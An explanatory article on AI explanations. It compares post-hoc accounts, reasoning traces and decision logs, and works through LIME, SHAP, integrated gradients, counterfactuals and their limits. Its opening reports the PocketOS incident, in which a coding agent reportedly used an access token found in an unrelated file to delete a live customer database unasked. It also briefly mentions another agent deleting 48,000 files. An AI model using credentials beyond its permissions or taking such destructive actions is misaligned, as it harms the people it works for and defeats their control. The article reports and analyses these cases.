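# Post-hoc explanations, faithful reasoning and auditable logs: what each shows about an AI decision, and what can be verified

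## What counts as an explanation of a neural network's decision?

An explanation of an AI system's decision is an account of why the system produced its output. Loan applicants ask for one when a bank's model rejects them, doctors ask when a program flags a scan, and engineers ask when software does something nobody requested. These requests are hard to meet because most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from very large sets of numbers adjusted during training, not from instructions that a person wrote for others to read.

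Vendors, researchers and regulators offer three different things as explanations of a neural network's decision. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of the decision produced afterwards, either by a separate method or by the model itself in reply to a question. A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer and on which the answer depends. A *decision log* is a record, made as the system runs, of inputs, software versions, outputs, actions and approvals. The three are easy to confuse, and an accident at a small software company in 2026 shows what goes wrong when people do.

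### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on the company's systems. An agent is a language model with tools that run some of its text as commands on a computer. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it hit a credential that did not match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command, volumeDelete, to Railway, the firm that hosts PocketOS's data. The command deleted the storage volume that held the live customer database, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

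Crane then asked the agent why. In a reply that Crane called a confession, the agent said it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", had not checked, and had not read Railway's documentation. It quoted the safety rules in force and added, "I violated every principle I was given."

Nearly everything the public knows about this comes from Crane. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, attributes the events to Crane throughout, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* has the word "reportedly" in its title. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had issued a statement by the time the data was restored. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, printed the same command and confirmed that Railway's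 servers had carried it out, as they would any request with a valid token. Crane had written that the backups were gone and that the newest recoverable copy was three months old, but Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen, and that Railway had since recovered the database in full.

The public has two of the three records one might want of this event. The logged call is available, at least in part, since both sides print the command, and the account given afterwards is available at length. The third record would be any reasoning the model wrote before it sent the command, but neither the text of Crane's post nor the press reports that followed it contain any.

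Some of the confession's claims can be checked. Railway confirms the deletion, and anyone with the conversation history could check that nobody asked for it. Crane says the rules the confession quotes are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own. A session log would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation. The guess about staging is the only part that answers Crane's question, but nothing on the public record supports or contradicts it, and even a perfect log of every command would not settle it.

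Some reporters were cautious about the agent's own account. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised taking the story with a grain of salt, since some of the details came from the chatbot. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asked how anyone could expect a chatbot that had just played a role in a major mistake to assign blame accurately. Human accounts deserve the same caution. Abdelwahab's statement that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated" is also a post-hoc explanation, and Abdelwahab's company had seen only a request arrive at its servers.

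In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (September 2026) reported a similar episode in which another coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

### What the network computes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

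output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice of f replaces any negative total with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the system is in use. The numbers the units compute are called *activations*, and the network recomputes them for each input.

Suppose a tiny network scores loan applications from two inputs, income (0.6) and debt (0.9). It has two middle units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative. The first computes 1.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1, which is 0.1. The second computes −0.5 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.9 − 0.2, which is 0.4. The final score is 1.5 × 0.1 − 2.0 × 0.4 + 0.3, or −0.35, and the bank refuses any application that scores below zero. These sums are the entire decision, but an applicant who receives them still does not know why the bank said no. To find out, someone has to set the debt to zero and run the network again, which raises the score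 to 1.53. The explanation that the debt caused the refusal comes from comparing the two runs and does not appear in the record of the first.

A language model does this kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. These pass through many layers, in which the numbers for each token mix with those for the tokens before it. At the end the model has a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

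probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / (sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j)

The software picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It produces all its output this way, including answers, shell commands and apologies.

Anyone with the weights, the exact input and the random draws could in principle write down every step behind the volumeDelete command. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token, so a command of fifty tokens would take ten trillion. Reading one per second would take more than 300,000 years. The lack of labels is a bigger problem than the length. In the loan example, the inputs had names and a reader could guess what the middle units did, but the intermediate numbers in a large model are unlabelled. The written record would therefore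 not identify any step as meaning "this volume belongs to staging", or show which step mattered.

Few people can produce even this useless record, because it requires *internal access*, the ability to see the network's weights and activations. Crane had only *black-box access*, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Most people who want an explanation of an AI decision have the same access as Crane or less. A refused loan applicant, for example, usually sees a single output and cannot send more inputs.

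### What each form claims

The software around the model writes the decision log as events happen. In the PocketOS case, that software is Cursor's application and Railway's servers. Someone who relies on a log is claiming that the recorded events happened in the recorded order, but makes no claim about why. Whether anyone could have altered the entries later is a question about the log's integrity, which arises even when the record is true.

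The model itself writes the reasoning trace before the answer, and since every new token depends on the text so far, the trace is one of the inputs to the answer. People who present a trace as an explanation are making a stronger claim, that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. This does not follow, because the layers do a great deal of computation for each token and the trace need not mention all of it. A model could write out a long derivation for an answer that its activations already made likely at the start.

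A post-hoc explanation is produced after the decision, either by the model or by an outside method. One outside method is *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for its share in the output; setting the loan applicant's debt to zero was a crude version. When the model produces the explanation, it runs the same token-by-token procedure on the conversation so far, which includes the text of its earlier command, with the question "why?" added at the end. The computation that led to the command can affect the reply only to the extent that processing the same text recreates it, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the reply will report it. The mechanism therefore gives no reason to assume that such replies are true. Researchers have tested them by experiment.

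### Faithful and plausible

The reply to Crane was detailed, contrite and convincing, and it gave the sort of reason a tired engineer might give. But a convincing explanation can still be wrong about what caused the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew together the terms now usually used for this distinction, which earlier researchers had used loosely. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it names the factors that caused the output and correctly describes how they led to it. A program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will become good at writing plausible explanations, but nothing in that training ensures that they are faithful.

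Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because one that looked like nonsense would at least put the judge on guard.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's workings, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility. They argue that testing whether explanations help people make better decisions does not measure faithfulness either, and give the example of an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation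 marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although none of the highlights show the system's real reasons.

A plausible story is also very easy to invent, as *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates. If an agent exceeds its permissions, one can say afterwards that finishing the task mattered more to it than the limit, and if it stops, one can say just as plausibly that it understood and respected the limit. Saying that the agent behaved *as though* the task came first is a fair description of its behaviour, but it becomes an explanation only with evidence about what went on inside the agent.

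What that evidence should be is harder to pin down. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of faithfulness that one could test, only three working assumptions behind the tests then in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two identically behaving models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation that changes a lot while the input and output hardly change is then suspect.
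- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest should then change the output.

All of these assumptions are open to doubt. Two pupils can get every answer in a test right by different methods. Even the toy loan network breaks the independence assumption, because removing the debt raises the score by 1.88 at the applicant's actual income but by only 1.55 at zero income. Jacovi and Goldberg do not commit to that assumption either.

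They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation short enough to read has to leave something out, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of similar inputs. On this view, no method is likely to support a vendor's claim that a system's explanations are completely faithful.

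### MYCIN, where the explanation was the computation

An obvious way around all this is to build a system whose explanation is its computation. Researchers at Stanford came close in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules taken from experts. Under Rule 9, for instance, if an organism was gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, MYCIN concluded with a strength of 0.8 that it was *Neisseria*. The program worked backwards from a goal such as "identify the organism". It looked for rules that could reach the goal, then tried to establish each rule's conditions through further rules or by asking the doctor.

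MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Edward Shortliffe, one of its designers, had added a command to display the LISP code for the rule the program was considering. The group realised that displaying the rule in English would tell a physician, at least partly, why the program was asking its question.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session with the finished version of MYCIN. The program displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints its current goal, which is to determine the organism's category. It then lists the facts already established, that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and prints rule 37, under which an infection from outside hospital would be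 evidence for one family of bacteria. Typing WHY again brings up the higher-level rule that needs the category. The doctor can also type HOW to see where an established fact came from. For the claim about oxygen, MYCIN prints rule 27, and for the staining result it prints "You said so" with the number of the question.

Crane's question to Cursor can be compared with a question to MYCIN. MYCIN kept a tree of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, including which rules failed and at which condition. It answered from that tree, so the rule it displayed was the rule it had used. However, its explanation routines could read the rules but not the code that decided which rule to try and when. Programmers had written their own understanding of that code into the routines, so this part of an explanation was only as good as their description.

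William Clancey, a member of the same group, then tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that the printed chain conveyed little. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, gives the example of a rule that a patient under eight should not receive the antibiotic tetracycline. MYCIN could print the rule and show that it had applied it. It could not explain that the drug binds in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, because no one had included that reason in the program, which did not need it to give the same advice.

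MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions. When a rule checked for meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial, an expert had chosen that order for a reason, but the program did not contain the reason. When MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids, it might have been only because it tried rules in numerical order. A student watching the screen could not tell whether the order reflected medical strategy or just the way the rules were numbered.

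The trace faithfully showed how the program got from the patient's data to its advice, but not why the steps were good ones. People who ask for an explanation often want both. But Clancey found that physicians often could not justify rules they believed in and followed, or came up with reasons so slowly and tentatively that these could hardly have been steps in their thinking. A justification can also be false even when the rule is correct. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research has since discredited that account, but it still helps students remember the rule.

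Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, called such justifications "post-hoc design rationales", which help a later reader see why someone wrote a rule but do not prove it right. As a young researcher, Clancey had labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. People could ask those doctors about MYCIN's rules. Nobody wrote the weights that produced the volumeDelete command, so Crane had no rule to print and no author to ask.

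## How are post-hoc explanations computed, and how much do they reveal?

A neural network has no readable list of rules, so people usually explain its decisions by changing the input and observing how the output changes. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all do this, but they try different changes and summarise the results differently, so they can give different explanations of the same decision.

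### LIME: a simple imitation of the model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The method is based on the assumption that a model too complicated to describe as a whole still behaves simply near any one input. It produces a short list of features with weights, which indicate what pushes the model's output up or down near that input.

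Suppose a classifier has filed a message under "atheism". LIME deletes random words from the message, thousands of times over, and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model (a weighted sum of a few words) that reproduces the classifier's outputs as well as possible, with most attention to the copies that closely resemble the original. For photographs it greys out patches instead of deleting words. In symbols:

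explanation of x = the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the real model, L measures how badly g imitates it near x, and Ω is a penalty for explanations that are too long to read. For linear explanations,

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, D is a copy's distance from the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

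LIME needs only black-box access and little computation. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, took under three seconds on a laptop. However, LIME cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal that the label depends on the tone, because the whole image is sepia. And if the model's output is highly non-linear even close to x, no linear model will approximate it well, although the user can measure how bad the fit is.

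To test whether LIME finds the right features, Ribeiro and colleagues trained product-review classifiers that used at most ten features for any review, so they knew which features LIME should find. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. The test only works on models that people can already read, so it doesn't show whether LIME does as well on a large network.

### Shapley values: sharing out the score

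*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. SHAP treats the input features as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for a given input and a reference output.

One way to compute a feature's share is to put the features in some order, switch them on one at a time, and note how much the output changes when this feature's turn comes. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

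φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. There are n features, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, and the first bracket is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With many features there are too many sets to try, so software estimates the average from a sample. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights instead of its distance weights.

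SHAP owes much of its appeal to Lundberg and Lee's proof that only one additive attribution method has all three of these properties. *Local accuracy* means that the features' shares and the reference output add up to the model's output. *Missingness* means that an absent feature gets a share of zero. *Consistency* means that a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features.

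The theorem takes v(S) as given, but someone has to define it. A model that expects income and debt cannot run on income alone, so the software must fill in a value for the debt. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, listed the ways researchers had done this and found that these methods "give very different results". Their own proposal, Baseline Shapley, takes the missing values from a reference input called the *baseline* and is simple enough to work through by hand.

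### One loan, several explanations

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan only if the applicant has an adequate income and no past default. Let x₁ be 1 if the income is adequate and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if there is no past default and 0 if there is, so that f = x₁ × x₂. An applicant who meets both conditions, written (1,1), gets an output of 1 and the loan. The table shows how much each feature changes the output when its value switches from the baseline's to the applicant's.

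| Baseline | Order | Change due to income | Change due to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | income, then record | f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 0 | f(1,1) − f(1,0) = 1 |
| (0,0) | record, then income | f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 | f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 0 |
| (0,0) | **average** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| (1,0) | income, then record | f(1,0) − f(1,0) = 0 | f(1,1) − f(1,0) = 1 |
| (1,0) | record, then income | f(1,1) − f(1,1) = 0 | f(1,1) − f(1,0) = 1 |
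| (1,0) | **average** | **0** | **1** |

If the baseline is (0,0), a person with a low income and a past default, income and record each get half the credit. If it is (1,0), a person with an adequate income and a past default, the record gets all the credit, because the applicant's income made no difference compared with that person. Both calculations are correct, and the model, the applicant and the decision are the same in each. A bank that would rather credit income can use the baseline (0,1), which gives income 1 and the record 0.

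Averaging over many baselines does not remove the choice. Suppose the bank uses its past applicants, of whom 80% had an adequate income and 50% a clean record, with no connection between the two. Then 10% of them are (0,0), 40% are (1,0), 10% are (0,1) and 40% are (1,1), which gives

income: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15

record: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45

The explanation of one person's loan decision depends on who else has applied. At another bank with the same model, where half the past applicants had an adequate income, both numbers would be 0.375.

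LIME's weights similarly depend on the chosen neighbourhood width σ. The original applicant and the versions with one or both features switched off give four points to fit. If all four count equally, each feature gets a weight of 0.5. As the neighbourhood narrows, both weights rise towards 1.

Real features are usually related to one another, which makes it harder to fill in missing values. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes three common methods: draw the values at random from the data, draw them from cases that match the known values, or follow a causal model of how the features affect each other. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that the second method, which sounds the most realistic, can credit features the model never uses. In one of their examples, the model is y², but half the credit goes to a second feature, x, because it is correlated with y in the data. They also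 trained a linear model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and all seven still received non-zero attributions. This could badly mislead an auditor checking whether a model uses applicants' sex. Random draws avoid that error, but they run the model on combinations of values that may never occur, where its output may mean little.

### Integrated gradients

The *gradient* of a model is the rate at which its output changes as each input changes slightly. As a measure of an input's importance, it fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

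Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The fraction α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For images, the usual baseline is all black. Each feature's score is the part of the total change in output attributed to it along this path, and the scores always add up to that change, a property called *completeness*. The method needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, but these normally require access to the model's internals.

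In the loan example, if x₁ and x₂ can take values between 0 and 1, the gradient for income at any point is x₂. Along the line from (0,0), x₂ equals α, and the area under α is 0.5, so each feature gets half. If the baseline is (1,0) instead, income does not change along the line, so it gets 0 and the record gets 1. These numbers are the same as before and depend on the baseline in the same way.

Integrated gradients was also claimed to be the only method that satisfies certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims, and proves corrected versions from different sets of axioms. A user can therefore choose the method by choosing axioms, but still has to choose the baseline.

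### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected applicant may care less about shares of credit than about what would have led to a different answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed answering that directly, with a statement such as "with £2,000 less debt you would have been approved". The explanation is a nearby input that gets the other decision:

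counterfactual = x + v, where v is the smallest change for which decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

The small loan network from earlier gave a score of −0.35 to an applicant with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.9. The score would have been above zero if the debt had been cut to 0.79, if the income had been raised to 0.73, or if the income had been raised to 0.66 and the debt cut to 0.84. The combined change is the smallest if a unit of income counts the same as a unit of debt, but only the debt change is useful to someone on a fixed salary. All three explanations are true of the model, and the choice between them depends on a measure of distance that somebody picked.

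An accurate counterfactual can also be useless to the applicant. If a bank rejects someone because of a past default, the counterfactual is that it would have approved them if they had never defaulted, which they can't change.

### When explanations disagree

Two attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1,3) and baseline (0,0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5, because the function stays at 0 unless both inputs change from the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who invented integrated gradients, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

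Different explanation algorithms tend to give widely different results, which researchers call the disagreement problem. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) and the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) both cite work by Krishna and colleagues for this finding. The position paper adds that tests of faithfulness conflict as well. A method can pass one test and fail another because the tests measure different things.

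They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Feature attribution was the most popular kind of explanation, but its users named 16 techniques. When asked why they had chosen their method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% popularity and 29.4% rigorous research. Nearly a quarter had either not checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. The sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests that people often choose between conflicting explanations based on which method is easiest to implement.

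Explanations can also differ because the models do. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports an experiment with a series of models that all had low error on the same task. SHAP produced different explanations for them and sometimes ranked the features in a different order. These differences are not necessarily errors in SHAP, since the models may work differently. But a bank that retrains its model every month may give customers new reasons every month, even if its decisions and their accuracy stay the same.

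*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked by computer in Lean, that this problem can't be fully fixed when features are correlated. Suppose income and rent rise and fall together, so that one good model relies mainly on income and an equally good one mainly on rent. If the bank swaps one model for the other, the ranking of the two features must either change or be wrong about one of the models. The only way to avoid both outcomes is to stop ranking the two features against each other.

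### Does the explanation depend on the model at all?

For images, a feature attribution is usually a *saliency map*, a picture in which brightness or colour shows how much each pixel counted. People find these maps persuasive when they highlight the bird in a photo of one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the network at all.

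"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps at each stage with the originals. If a method explains what a network has learned, its maps should be very different once all the weights are random.

Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were randomized. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

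With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero. But the outline of the bird was still visible, because the formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, and with a black baseline this copies the photograph into the map. Someone judging by eye would have accepted the map as an explanation of a network whose weights were random.

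In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as though its shape had mattered to the prediction.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images and the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Failing on ordinary photographs is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing is also weak evidence in a method's favor, because it shows only that the map changes with the network's weights. It doesn't show that the map marks the right pixels, which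 are unknown for most networks.

### What attributions cannot tell you

Models that behave differently can produce the same attributions, even when the attributions are computed correctly. The bank's model x₁ × x₂ gave the applicant shares of 0.5 and 0.5 with the baseline (0,0). A model that averages the two features, (x₁ + x₂)/2, also gives this applicant a score of 1 and the same shares. But a past default would have cut the score to 0 under the bank's model and only to 0.5 under the averaging model. Someone who sees only the attributions cannot tell how much a default would have lowered the score.

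Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, like SHAP and integrated gradients, and also *linear*. Linear means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have got on its own. The theorem concerns questions about how the model behaves near a given input, such as whether a slightly higher income would help.

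The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. If an applicant scores 0.7 and the average is 0.5, the attribution to income is +0.2, whether the score is rising, falling or flat at the applicant's income. With more features, the proof shows that for any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. It follows that for any rule that uses attributions to decide between two kinds of behaviour,

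specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

These are the rates at which the rule correctly identifies each of the two kinds, in the worst case over the possible models. A coin toss also gives rates that add up to 1.

The theorem needs some assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and for them the attributions are reliable.

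It is also a worst-case result, and attributions may work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and took 20 test examples. To get the true answers, they varied one feature at a time and ran the network again. Then they checked whether the attributions predicted which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but failed on others. Every method was near chance on images, but the test treated each pixel as a separate feature, and people don't read saliency maps one pixel at a time.

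As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model until one knows it, which is also how the true answers were obtained. They can guarantee the result if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. For ten features, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with no false alarms, over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%. A bank can easily run that many queries, but a customer with one rejection letter cannot.

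Many models could have made the same decision on a given input, and an explanation should help its recipient narrow them down. Günther and colleagues call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs. They proved that common explanations fail even this weak requirement when the model could be arbitrarily complex. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. For example, adding tiny wiggles to a straight line hardly affects its predictions, but the gradient at any one point is then the slope of a wiggle and reveals nothing about the line.

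The same methods become informative once the recipient knows a suitable limit on the model's complexity, such as a maximum tree depth or a bound on how quickly the gradient can change. A vendor could make its explanations more useful by disclosing such a limit and providing evidence for it. A counterfactual is informative even for complex models if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because every closer input must then get the same decision as the original. Most software searches for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

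### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people contest decisions as well as understand them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far they do, and cites critics who doubt that laypeople have the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret such explanations correctly. A result by Freiesleben, Meding and König suggests that knowledge would not be enough. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), they assume an applicant whose intuitions about lending are entirely right, and show that the usual explanations still do not prove the decision wrong.

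A wrong decision here is one that goes against the lender's own policy. The lender wants to approve anyone whose true probability of repaying, given the recorded features, is above some threshold. But it has only a model's estimate of that probability, so it sometimes rejects people it should accept under its policy.

A post-hoc explanation can show that a model makes errors on cases similar to a rejected loan applicant's without showing that it was wrong to reject that applicant. Suppose a counterfactual shows that an almost identical person would have got the loan. If the two should be treated alike, the model is wrong about one of them, but it may be the other person who should have been rejected. Or suppose LIME gives the size of the loan a positive weight, so that asking for more money seems to improve the applicant's chances. If that is absurd, the model's estimates are off for some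 similar cases, perhaps only for larger loans than the one this applicant wanted. The same goes for Anchors, a method that finds a simple rule under which the decision almost always stays the same. Since most models have errors somewhere, an error on similar cases is weak evidence about any one decision. One variant of SHAP does not establish even an error on similar cases, because its numbers depend heavily on the model's outputs for people very unlike the applicant.

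Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may rightly treat an otherwise similar 17-year-old and 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision. The first is that the lender had wrong data and the model approves the corrected application, which an applicant can show only if they can run the model on new inputs. The second is relevant evidence outside the model's features, such as dated drafts from a student whom a detector has flagged for cheating. The third comes from training many models by the same process that produced the lender's. If 70 out of 100 reject the applicant and 30 approve, at least 30 of the models are wrong, whichever decision is correct. Since the lender picked one of these models more or less arbitrarily, the chance that its decision is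 wrong is at least about 30%.

Doctors who look at heatmaps have a similar problem. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether an anatomically sensible map is a sign that the classifier's finding is correct, and found that it was not across two network designs, three explanation methods and three sites in two countries. Wrong findings usually came with maps as plausible as those for correct findings, and the maps added at most negligible information beyond the model's own confidence score. For some of these networks, the map was an exact mathematical breakdown of the score across the image, so it was faithful to the score but could not provide an independent check on it.

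### Where attributions have helped

The best evidence that attributions are useful comes from people using them to look for faults in a model or its data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it got 94% of held-out messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data got 88.6% on the original test but 69.0% on the web pages. People without machine-learning training who compared LIME explanations of the two classifiers were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages, even though its test score was lower.

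Other participants used the explanations to repair the bad classifier. They marked words that seemed irrelevant, Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the model without them, and new participants repeated the process. The three rounds of marking behind each final classifier took participants about 11 minutes in total, and the final classifiers did much better on the web pages.

The best-known experiment in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. It was trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to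 25. The effect is large, though some of it may come from seeing the same pictures twice.

In all these cases, an explanation gave someone an idea they could check in another way, for instance by removing the suspect words and measuring accuracy again. An attribution that is sometimes wrong is still useful for that, but it is much less useful to a person who receives a single explanation as the final account of a decision.

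In the survey of practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% said that explanation methods had helped significantly and 32.4% said that they had helped moderately. However, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and people who had found the methods helpful may have been more likely to respond.

Research has done little to close that gap. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method, 11% as formally defining their goal, and 11% as including a study with users. The model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. They want researchers to settle what explanations are for before producing more methods. They argue that deep learning could advance by trial and error, with theory following later, because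 predictive accuracy gave it a clear measure of progress, which explainability lacks.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

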